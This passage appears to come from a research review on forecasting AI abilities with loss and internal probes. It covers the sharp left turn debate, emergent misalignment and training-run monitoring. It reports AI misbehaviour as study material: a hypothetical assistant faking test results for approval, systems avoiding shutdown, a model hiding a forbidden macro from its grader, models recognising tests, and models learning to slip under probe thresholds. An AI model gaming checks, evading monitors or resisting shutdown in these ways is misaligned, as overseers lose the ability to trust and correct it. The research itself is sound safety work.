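| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss is useless for ranking the four OpenAI models on the index, since the correlation between the two is 0.08. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index, and GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but ranks third. However, Kaplan chose these examples to make this point, and they come from the period when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Over the longer span from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, loss and ability have both improved greatly. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of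 their curves are comparable.

According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training setup or the evaluation format, and that a limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable, but it has infinite loss on ordinary text because it gives some actual tokens zero probability. Internal measures can be manipulated too. When Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks jointly with a board probe, the probe became more accurate but the networks hardly became more reliable.

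### Loss combined with the release date

Ivanov also tested the relation between loss and ability on a broader set of models. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

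Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the index. The formula predicts that a model released a year after another with the same loss will score 6.9 points higher, about half the 13.3 points per year gained by the best open-weight models. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of code, which Ord had criticized because newer models train on more of it.

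Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading closed models, and Kaplan's examples suggest that it may not. The Sonnet models gained 10 points at nearly equal loss in about eight months, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about eleven months. These gains are at least two to three times as fast as Ivanov's rate. The cases are hand-picked, but a 2024 forecast based on Ivanov's rate would have badly underestimated them.

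The release date is a proxy for everything that improved outside pretraining. It is a crude predictor, but a forecaster knows it in advance without extra work. A probe would have to beat a forecast made from pretraining loss and release date.

### What an internal measure would have to add

A probe that correlates with later ability may only repeat what loss already shows, since both improve as training goes on. The relevant quantity is the partial correlation, which measures how well the probe predicts ability among models with the same loss:

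r(probe, ability | loss) = (r_PA − r_LA · r_PL) / √((1 − r_LA²)(1 − r_PL²))

Here r_PA is the correlation between the probe and ability, r_LA between loss and ability, and r_PL between the probe and loss. Loss is negated so that higher is better.

Suppose the probe's correlation with ability is 0.80 and that of loss is 0.85. If the probe and loss correlate at 0.90, the probe's partial correlation with ability, controlling for loss, is 0.15, and the probe explains about 2% of the variation in ability that loss leaves unexplained. If they correlate at only 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.82, and the probe explains about two thirds of that variation. An internal measure is therefore most valuable when it differs from loss, even if it predicts no better on its own. A full test would also hold benchmark scores and release date fixed.

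The timing of the measurements matters as much as their accuracy. In Howe's small networks, a loss threshold ranked the runs as well as the internal sign did but gave far less warning of induction. A fair comparison would limit every predictor to data available at the same time. Epoch AI's procedure would suit this well. Researchers would fit each forecast to earlier models, predict the results of models from the next six months, and check whether adding the probe reduces the error.

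A probe on a base model cannot account for later reinforcement learning any better than loss can. GPT-4o and o1 have the same reported loss, which suggests that they share a base model. If they do, any measurement of that base model, including a probe, gives the same result for both and cannot predict their different index scores of 127 and 142.5. The difference came from later training, which the developer had not yet chosen when the base model was measured.

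Probing a base model might still reveal how well it would respond to a given course of post-training. Two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B responded differently to identical training, but Wen and colleagues had picked out the better one with behavioral tests, so a probe would have to outperform those tests too. Researchers could also probe a model during reinforcement learning, when its activations reflect the new training. But by then the developer can test the model directly, so a probe is useful only if it reveals something the test scores do not yet show.

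No published study appears to have made this comparison on large models. Ivanov's regression has the right form, but its second predictor is a date rather than an internal measure. Wen and colleagues correlated RankMe and other internal measures with success at different checkpoints of large models, but their baseline was a random measure, not a forecast from loss and scores. Huang and colleagues compared internal measures with output confidence, but only for predicting which of a finished model's answers would be right.

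The small number of models is a serious obstacle. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, researchers need nearly 90 independent models. Ivanov had 19, and OpenAI's record contains 13 from a single company. Checkpoints of one run are far more numerous, but neighboring ones are nearly identical and add little evidence. Trying many layers and probes on so few models would also produce some strong correlations by chance, so researchers would have to choose the measure on one set of models and test it on another.

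## The argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment

A forecast of what a model will be able to do does not cover what it will use those abilities for. Developers train models to be honest, avoid harm and accept correction, and they need to know whether this behavior will persist in unfamiliar situations. A system is aligned if its choices favor the outcomes its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so trained good behavior could fail to persist after a rapid gain in general ability. He called such a gain a "sharp left turn".

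### The argument in steps

1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Soares compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which are few and simple but apply everywhere.
2. Reality corrects false beliefs in every domain. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and training reduces the error.
3. Nothing similar corrects values. If a learned goal matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere, training finds no error to correct.
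4. At some point a system's general ability rises quickly, and it starts to work well in domains far from its training, such as bioengineering.
5. The system now has options that it never had in training, and the learned and intended goals may favor different ones. Almost any goal also gives the system a reason to avoid being shut down.
6. The system's abilities therefore carry over to the new domains, but its good behavior may not.

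*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate, quotes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the contrast between steps 2 and 3 is clearest. Soares's own version is stronger than step 6 because it predicts that alignment will fail unless somebody finds a technical solution.

Soares imagines a team that trains its systems to follow goals stated in English, to let certain game characters shut them down, and to answer moral questions correctly. The systems then suddenly become much more capable. They still avoid assuming that bad outcomes are unlikely, as they were trained to, because that assumption is a mistake about the world. But their training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown interferes with whatever they now pursue.

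The real-world example is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes, but it led them to enjoy food and sex rather than to want to spread their genes. Human intelligence later enabled people to land on the Moon, but they also used it to invent condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

### One world model, many goals

World models enter the argument at steps 1 and 3. A system that plans can score each action a in situation s by

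value of a = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′), summed over outcomes s′

The world model, P, gives the probability of each outcome, and the goal, U, gives each outcome's value. The theorems on competent agents show that these agents must have learned P. The theorems do not determine U, and the same P works with any U.

Suppose a coding assistant can either fix a bug or fake the test result. In training, reviewers check everything it does, but later it works on a large project that nobody checks closely.

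| Action | Code works | Approved in training | Approved on the large project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fake the result | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Suppose one coding assistant aims to produce working code and another aims to win approval. Both fix bugs in training, but on a large project the first still fixes them while the second fakes the result. Nothing in training distinguishes the two assistants, and both can have the same accurate world model.

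A better world model can even make behavior worse. If the second assistant wrongly estimated that a fake fix had an 80% chance of approval, it would still fix the bug. If that estimate were corrected to 95%, it would submit the fake fix instead.

The taxi network is a small example of this separation, since it used the same map of Manhattan for every destination and encoded the destination in a separate signal.

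### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, gives five reasons to expect the opposite of what Soares predicts:

- Developers who train a model on human feedback use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. A small network or a single linear layer on top of the language model is often enough, which suggests that judging is easy.
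- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually do fine. A system that is unsure how to achieve something has no such simple fallback.
- Checking is generally easier than producing. It takes much less work to verify a proof than to find one.
- People rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't bring it about.
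- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

These reasons rest on a claim about world models. Human values are fairly simple, and people discuss them constantly, so a model that learns to predict human text also learns those values. The values can then guide a system well beyond its present abilities. Byrnes gives the example of a person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one.

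Millidge makes a strong case that a model will understand human values. Soares accepts that models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, but doesn't think this is much evidence about alignment. They disagree about whether human values will control what the model does.

The reward model adds a single linear layer on top of the activations, which has the same form as a linear probe. Its success shows that human approval can be decoded from the activations, but doesn't show that it controls the model's answers.

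Training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, so a reward model's mistakes have more influence than a probe's. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans is harmful but wrongly gets the top score. A system that searches 5,000 random plans for the highest score has a 99% chance of coming across at least one of these. Millidge acknowledges this weakness and does not claim to fully understand how training instills values in an agent.

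### Goals made from the world model's concepts

Others argue that a goal defined over a world model inherits the model's ability to generalize. If M(s) is the model's description of situation s, the goal takes the form

U(s) = u(M(s))

Suppose a system's goal is to keep patients healthy. When its world model learns to predict the effects of a new drug, the goal applies to that drug without further training. A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that the goals of well-educated adults generalize well in this way because adults form them from concepts instead of simple sensations such as sweetness.

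A good world model gives us good reason to expect a system's goals to generalize far, but this applies to bad goals too. "Patients are healthy" and "the records show healthy patients" are both concepts in a good model of a hospital, and both extend to cases involving a new drug. A better world model makes it possible to connect the system's behavior to the right concept, but developers still have to make that connection.

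A concept may also fail to improve along with the rest of the model. A system could learn about a new kind of patient without linking that knowledge to the concept its goal depends on, much as Park's network stored some invented cities outside its map of real ones.

### The dispute over evolution

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap in ability had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, so only genetic changes accumulate. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, keeping even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned would have made progress about 100,000 times faster than evolution alone. AI developers already put most of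 their computation into one large training run, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of faster progress.

Pope also denies that humans are an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are more like two networks trained on different data than one network tested in two environments.

A comment under Soares's post argues that evolution selected behavior directly, whereas an AI that plans learns a world model, a reward function and a plan separately. The AI can test its plan against the world model in any situation, so the plan should generalize best. The reward function is still a problem, because human preferences are complex and the data about them may contain systematic errors.

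As positive evidence, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. Anyone can test these pairs, which makes the proposal more practical than most in the debate. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new architecture may need new ones. This exception covers the probes a forecaster would use to look for world models.

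Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) accepts the analogy but draws the opposite conclusion. If evolutionary success is measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. Critics reply that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to others, and that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Because the two sides judge evolution against different goals, it is a poor test of whether a goal survived.

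Pope's objections weaken the evidence for step 4, the sudden rise in general ability. They have less effect on steps 2 and 3, which don't depend on evolution.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but still expects trouble. Humans today have much the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago, yet they have transformed their situation by inventing ideas, keeping the ones that make sense and building on them. An AI that could do the same would keep creating options that its developers had never considered. New abilities would survive these changes because the AI could find out whether its ideas were true by testing them against the world, but those tests would not show whether the ideas were good.

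For Byrnes, the answer therefore depends partly on supervision, with Millidge's optimism most plausible while people can judge each new option as it appears, and Soares's pessimism most plausible when AI systems work alone for long periods. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not yet do this kind of open-ended learning to any significant degree, and that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. AI has since proved famous conjectures, but mathematics has automatic proof checkers, so this progress is weaker evidence about fields where a system must judge its own ideas.

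### The 2026 restatement

A 2026 forum post restates the pessimistic case without relying on evolution. It argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps capabilities generalize more than it helps good values generalize.

First, general ability lowers almost any training loss. A developer who accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still get a more knowledgeable model. Mistakes in training a model to have good values do more harm. Suppose raters prefer a flattering falsehood to an honest answer in 10% of comparisons. A model that always gives raters what they want will beat an honest model in those comparisons, so training favors it.

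Second, capable systems correct their own mistakes about the world. For example, a model might learn that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge and the calculations fail, it can trace the error and drop the rule. But a model might also learn to value both kindness and making people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but it can judge that desire only by the values it already has, so it might drop either the desire or kindness.

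This second argument is the best support for step 3, because it shows how the difference could persist after training ends. Its weak point is the assumption that training leaves a model with a mixture of values and no strong tendency to defer to people. If a model reliably had the goal of learning what its developers intended, their answers to its questions would give it an outside check. The post accepts this but argues that developers would first have to instill that goal cleanly.

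### Emergent misalignment

Soares's prediction is about systems after a leap in ability, so experiments on today's models cannot test it directly. Soares also concedes that most of the early evidence is already available, so skeptics may stay unconvinced until it is too late. Experiments can, however, test whether trained values apply only in situations similar to the training examples or generalize more widely.

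Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that bad values can generalize broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did.

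In a control experiment, training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The original model had therefore learned more than a habit of writing bad code, and it seems to have picked up something about the sort of assistant that would deceive a user.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with medical advice. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers to medical questions. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores on three alignment tests outside health fell about as much, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

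In one explanation, world models play a direct role. To predict human text, a model has to represent many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Post-training then selects one character for the assistant, and a few thousand examples of bad conduct may select a different one. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that earlier researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters, and that steering along them made the model misbehave across many tasks.

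Emergent misalignment is a problem for both sides. It counts against the idea that values always generalize poorly, since what models learned from narrow training spread to many unrelated subjects. But it also shows that a small amount of further training can undo good behavior, and that developers may not foresee what a model will learn from that training.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial behavior

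Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations in 12 domains, including law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

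The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and safety tests that the researchers had not built from this data. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on 3.

A stricter version used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores mean better behavior.

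| Test outside health | Usual training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference is not statistically significant. The first is large, but the model still cheated often.

The gains came from rewarding the beneficial traits, not from the conversations themselves. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, which could explain part of the improvement. But among questions that both models answered, the new model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

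The model might also have learned to recognize tests. To check, the researchers looked at the 16 tests that used data from real users. The new model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, so the average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points. The effect on real conversations is probably genuine, but the headline figure may overstate it.

The training also gave some protection against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's scores on the three alignment tests outside health fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. But the comparison model for this experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

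These results count against a version of Soares's argument in which trained good behavior is always a set of narrow patches. They also don't show a tradeoff between capabilities and alignment, since the new model's scores on science questions and software tasks rose by 4.7 and 7.1 points. *Selective Generalization*, by contrast, reports a consistent tradeoff between the two in fine-tuning. None of the tests involved a large gain in capabilities after alignment training, which is when Soares expects alignment to fail.

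Other methods have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on either aligned or misaligned documents before its final fine-tuning. The effect was clear on tests that closely resembled the documents and smaller on tests that resembled them less. On realistic conversations and agent tasks, the type of document made little difference.

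*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had more success with documents that discuss the rules a model should follow. Two models that received identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which rules the earlier documents discussed. This is encouraging because it means developers can influence how a model generalizes. It also supports step 3, because the same examples of good behavior were compatible with more than one set of values.

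### Forecasting a goal's reach and its content

A coherent world model would help forecast how widely an AI can pursue a learned goal. An AI that represents hospitals accurately, even in unfamiliar circumstances, can pursue any goal about patients there, good or bad. It will pursue all such goals less effectively if its representation breaks down. An accurate world model therefore makes it more important to know which goal the AI has learned.

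An accurate world model is weak evidence about which goal an AI system has learned. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a coding assistant has learned to seek approval, and a probe then shows that the assistant accurately represents which work the reviewers check. If assistants are equally likely to have this representation whether or not they seek approval, the chance stays at 20%. If 90% of approval-seeking assistants and 60% of the others would have it, the chance rises only to 27%.

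Good scores on alignment tests are limited evidence too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that a model must behave well for the right reasons for developers to trust it where they cannot check its behavior. The tests also predict one another poorly. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between alignment tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, so a model's rank on one test typically accounts for about 1% of the variation in its rank on another.

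Researchers could instead probe for the goal itself. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues could fit a probe for the destination because it was listed at the start of every ride. Nobody has such labels for a language model's goals, and training examples can't supply them if an honest assistant and an approval-seeking one behave identically on those examples.

Probes for character traits partly avoid this problem. In a summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes persona vectors, which researchers find by comparing examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers can use the vector to raise or lower the trait, but it does not capture a model's full concept of something like evil. They must also name the trait in advance. Even a probe for a relevant trait may give no useful warning, as with the monitor for emergent misalignment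 that rarely fired beforehand.

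## Following probes through a frontier training run

Suppose a developer is about to pretrain a language model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer, which gives it roughly 65 billion weights. A monitoring team wants early warning of new abilities from the model's internals. Researchers who studied Othello and Manhattan had a true board or map for every input and could take their time examining the finished network. This team has neither advantage, and it can watch only one run.

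### Choosing what to probe for

The team can write tasks whose answers it knows by construction. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this for binding, the ability to keep track of which item goes with which. Their prompts, which resemble those in *Legible Failures*, pair one-word tasks with entities and add distracting words. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over pretraining, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. But there was no detectable difference in when the two began to rise, so the probe gave no measurable lead time. The probe's accuracy was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is hard to date the start of its rise.

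Labeling a state is harder when the model has to work it out instead of copying it from the prompt. In a task about the changing contents of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified the initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy and the current contents with at most 29%. For an ability such as finding security flaws in software, a team might not know which states to label.

Another option is a correctness probe, which is trained on labels of the model's own successes and failures. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe trained on the Apertus-8B checkpoint at step 400,000 still predicted success on benchmark questions at step 2,627,000, with an AUC of 0.74. Training such a probe requires no theory of the ability, but the model must already succeed sometimes. Because the probe needs the later checkpoint's activations, it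 can replace some testing of that checkpoint but can't forecast results before the checkpoint exists.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are small networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. They can do this only once the feature has formed, and they still have to guess which future ability it might support.

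### Frozen, refitted and realigned probes

Training keeps changing the activations, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint gradually stops working. Suppose a network has two activations per token and a probe returns the first. For one token the activations are (3, 1), so the probe returns 3. If further training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 3) and the frozen probe returns −1, even though the network still holds the same information.

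Besides refitting the probe, which can inflate its score, the team can run the same texts through both checkpoints and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones:

a_old ≈ A · a_new + b

The original probe then reads the mapped activations. In the example, A turns (−1, 3) back into (3, 1). Fitting the map requires no labels.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that this kind of realignment restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested safety probes on models with 2 and 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, whereas quantization (storing the weights less precisely) did so in only 1%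 to 3%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least. In a follow-up test, realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

These results come from models that could already represent the property. Realignment can't follow a property that the earlier checkpoint did not represent, and such properties matter most for forecasting. The team therefore also needs to refit probes and check them against control tasks.

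Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code and found that a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while a refitted probe's fell to 79%. A team using only the frozen probe would have measured a decline about twice as large as with the refitted probe.

Anchored probes avoid some of this drift because they represent each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts. These similarities stay the same if all the activations rotate together. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), anchored probes did about as well as ordinary ones on a single model and held up better after updates, though some transfers were weak.

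### Crosscoders

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, they get dictionaries that do not correspond. Feature 12 in one may have nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that learns one dictionary for several sources of activations. For two checkpoints with activations a₁ and a₂, a crosscoder computes

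f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

â₁ = D₁f + b₁ and â₂ = D₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own weights for reading features (E) and for reconstructing activations (D). Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalizes active features, so only a few are active at once.

The length of a feature's column in D₁ or D₂ shows how strongly the corresponding checkpoint represents the feature. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the later checkpoint's share is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to that checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* replaces these lengths with the feature's estimated effect on the model's answers, so the share measures when the model uses the feature, not just when it represents it.

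In Pythia-1B, the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens accounted for 2%, 68% and 30% of the effect of a detector for plural nouns that refer to people. The last checkpoint accounted for 99% of the effect of a detector for prepositions. New features kept appearing after accuracy on the grammar test had leveled off, so a crosscoder can detect changes that don't show up in a test score. But the researchers chose their checkpoints partly by looking for jumps in accuracy, and chose features by their effect on a known test. A team watching a live run could not use either method for an ability that had not yet appeared.

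The features that interest a forecaster most are those found in only one of two models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that these features tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) describes an alternative that starts with a dictionary of the original model's features and fine-tunes it along with the model, so that researchers can follow each feature as it changes.

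Compute also limits the use of crosscoders. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates that comparing one layer across two checkpoints of a model with a billion weights takes six hours on one A100 processor. At that rate, comparing each of 100 checkpoints with the next would take about 600 hours. The paper also predicts difficulties for models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Storing the activations

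If the team saves every activation for one million token positions, each checkpoint requires

1,000,000 positions × 80 layers × 8,192 values × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 terabytes

For 100 checkpoints that is 131 terabytes. The weights take up only a tenth as much, about 130 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per weight.

Saving only 100,000 positions and four layers reduces the total 200-fold, to 6.6 gigabytes per checkpoint. Saving far fewer positions would make realignment unreliable, because fitting an unrestricted map between lists of 8,192 numbers requires more than 8,192 examples.

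Random sampling also captures too few examples of rare states to train a probe. If a relevant state occurs at one position in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 positions contains about ten examples. The team should therefore save the positions where its test prompts require an answer. Choosing layers in advance is riskier, because Beckmann and colleagues needed the finished taxi network to decide which layer to read.

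Averages take up even less space. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint. At this model's width, such an average would take 16 kilobytes per layer, but nobody could later use it to fit a probe to individual examples. Keeping the weights is the best safeguard, because the team can then recompute any activation it later needs.

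### Checking the checkpoints

Each checkpoint file must also contain the weights from the training step on its label. Xun found that one public version of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step numbers. According to a community report, this affected steps 0 to 6,300. Any measurement on those files would stay flat and then jump at the first genuine checkpoint, which could easily be mistaken for sudden learning. Xun caught the problem by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file's entire contents, and then used an intact version. Ravulapalli and Chadha left this model out of their study. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes a separate defect in a Pythia-1B checkpoint.

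Comparing hashes between checkpoints catches duplicates but not other file errors. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a conversion between file formats that swapped the rows and columns of some of gpt-oss-20b's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so no check of their dimensions caught the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48 and still improved from there. The team can detect such errors by measuring each loaded checkpoint's loss and comparing it with the training log.

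Hardware faults can corrupt the training run itself. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine that silently produced wrong arithmetic during training. Laguna's developers regularly check that the copies of the model training in parallel have identical hashes.

### One run without controls

Small networks take little enough compute that Howe could train dozens of them, including some that could not learn induction, and so measure false alarms. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs with different seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, but not for the largest Pythia models. Nobody is likely to repeat a frontier run just to calibrate a monitor, let alone train a second frontier model without the data that an ability requires.

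Without such controls, the team cannot tell a false alarm from a long lead time. Even a silent monitor proves little. If n runs without the ability produce no alarms, the highest false-alarm rate still consistent with this at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 95% for one run, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. If the only frontier run gains the ability, there are no such runs.

The team can partly make up for this within the run by adding control tasks. For example, it could fit a probe for the random locker numbers of invented employees who never appear in the training data, so any alarm would be false. But this detects only probes that learn the task themselves, not cases where the model forms a real representation but never gains the ability, as happened in some of Howe's arithmetic networks.

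The team could also follow many abilities at once and count those that never appear. The alarms for different abilities would not be independent, because one change in the data or learning rate could set off many together. Small runs with the relevant data removed provide independent controls, but only for abilities that small models can learn.

### Post-training and the pressure to look good

Alarm thresholds set during pretraining may not apply afterward. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-2-7B through its public post-training stages. Supervised fine-tuning reduced binding errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and raised the probe's accuracy from 79% to 95%. Later stages changed little. A planned change of training method can raise a probe's accuracy this much, so the team needs new thresholds for each stage.

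An indicator also loses value once training optimizes it. Suppose harmful answers average 4 on a probe and harmless ones 1, and the monitor flags anything above 2.5. If training penalizes high scores, the model can lower both averages by 2. Harmful answers then average 2 and escape detection, although the gap between the groups is still 3. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained against a frozen probe. The harmful answers crossed the probe's boundary, but a fresh probe would have separated them from the harmless ones.

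Optimizing for a probe score can also make it misleadingly high. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep chosen words decodable, and the AUC of a newly trained probe rose from about 0.8 to at least 0.97. Yet replacing the activations that held this content barely changed the model's behavior. The chess networks trained jointly with a board probe had the same problem. Choosing between training settings by their probe scores would have a similar but weaker effect, so the team should exclude some probes from all such decisions.

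### Natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a laboratory reading the internals of its leading models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by

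fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The autoencoders they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. They need no labels, so auditors can find things they had not thought to look for.

Anthropic used the method in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a training transcript from Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite an instruction not to, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

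The most useful result for forecasting is about whether the model recognizes tests. The researchers sampled descriptions from Opus 4.6's answers on 16 evaluations and counted the answers in which at least one description mentioned being tested. These made up more than 5% of answers on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so an internal measure can show when test scores deserve less trust. However, the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, and the same method also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

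The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes, especially those that recur across neighboring tokens, and to confirm them by other methods. Dingeto audited a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing the specific claims in its descriptions one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims, although this test probably misses some. A description that mentions a new ability is therefore a reason to test for that ability, not evidence that the model has it.

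### Published use during training

The two Anthropic cases come close to monitoring during training, since they involve early checkpoints and training transcripts. But in the language case the odd behavior had already appeared, and neither case involved forecasting an ability.

Other published uses during training mainly check that training is working. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends measuring every 25 to 50 steps how far the model's general behavior has drifted from the base model. At each checkpoint, it also measures how the activations have moved and, in models that send tokens to specialized subnetworks, whether any subnetworks have fallen out of use. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that developers also use probes to detect misuse of released models. No laboratory appears to have published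 a forecast of a new ability made from internal measures during a frontier run.

Outsiders can't fill this gap, because they have no access to the intermediate checkpoints of leading closed models. They can study the checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and Apertus, but those models are much weaker. Companies have begun to publish their loss curves, and a developer could publish probe scores too without releasing weights. If it also published each checkpoint's hash at the time, an auditor given access later could confirm that the files were the originals.

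### A minimal monitoring design

A team could start with about 20 abilities and proceed as follows:

1. Before training, define each ability as a fixed score on a behavioral test, and write labeled tasks for the simpler skills it seems to require. Drop tasks that a probe solves almost from the start, as probes did in Pythia.
2. Train small models with and without the relevant data, and use them to set the alarm thresholds.
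3. Save a checkpoint after every 1% of the run. Record its hash and check its loss.
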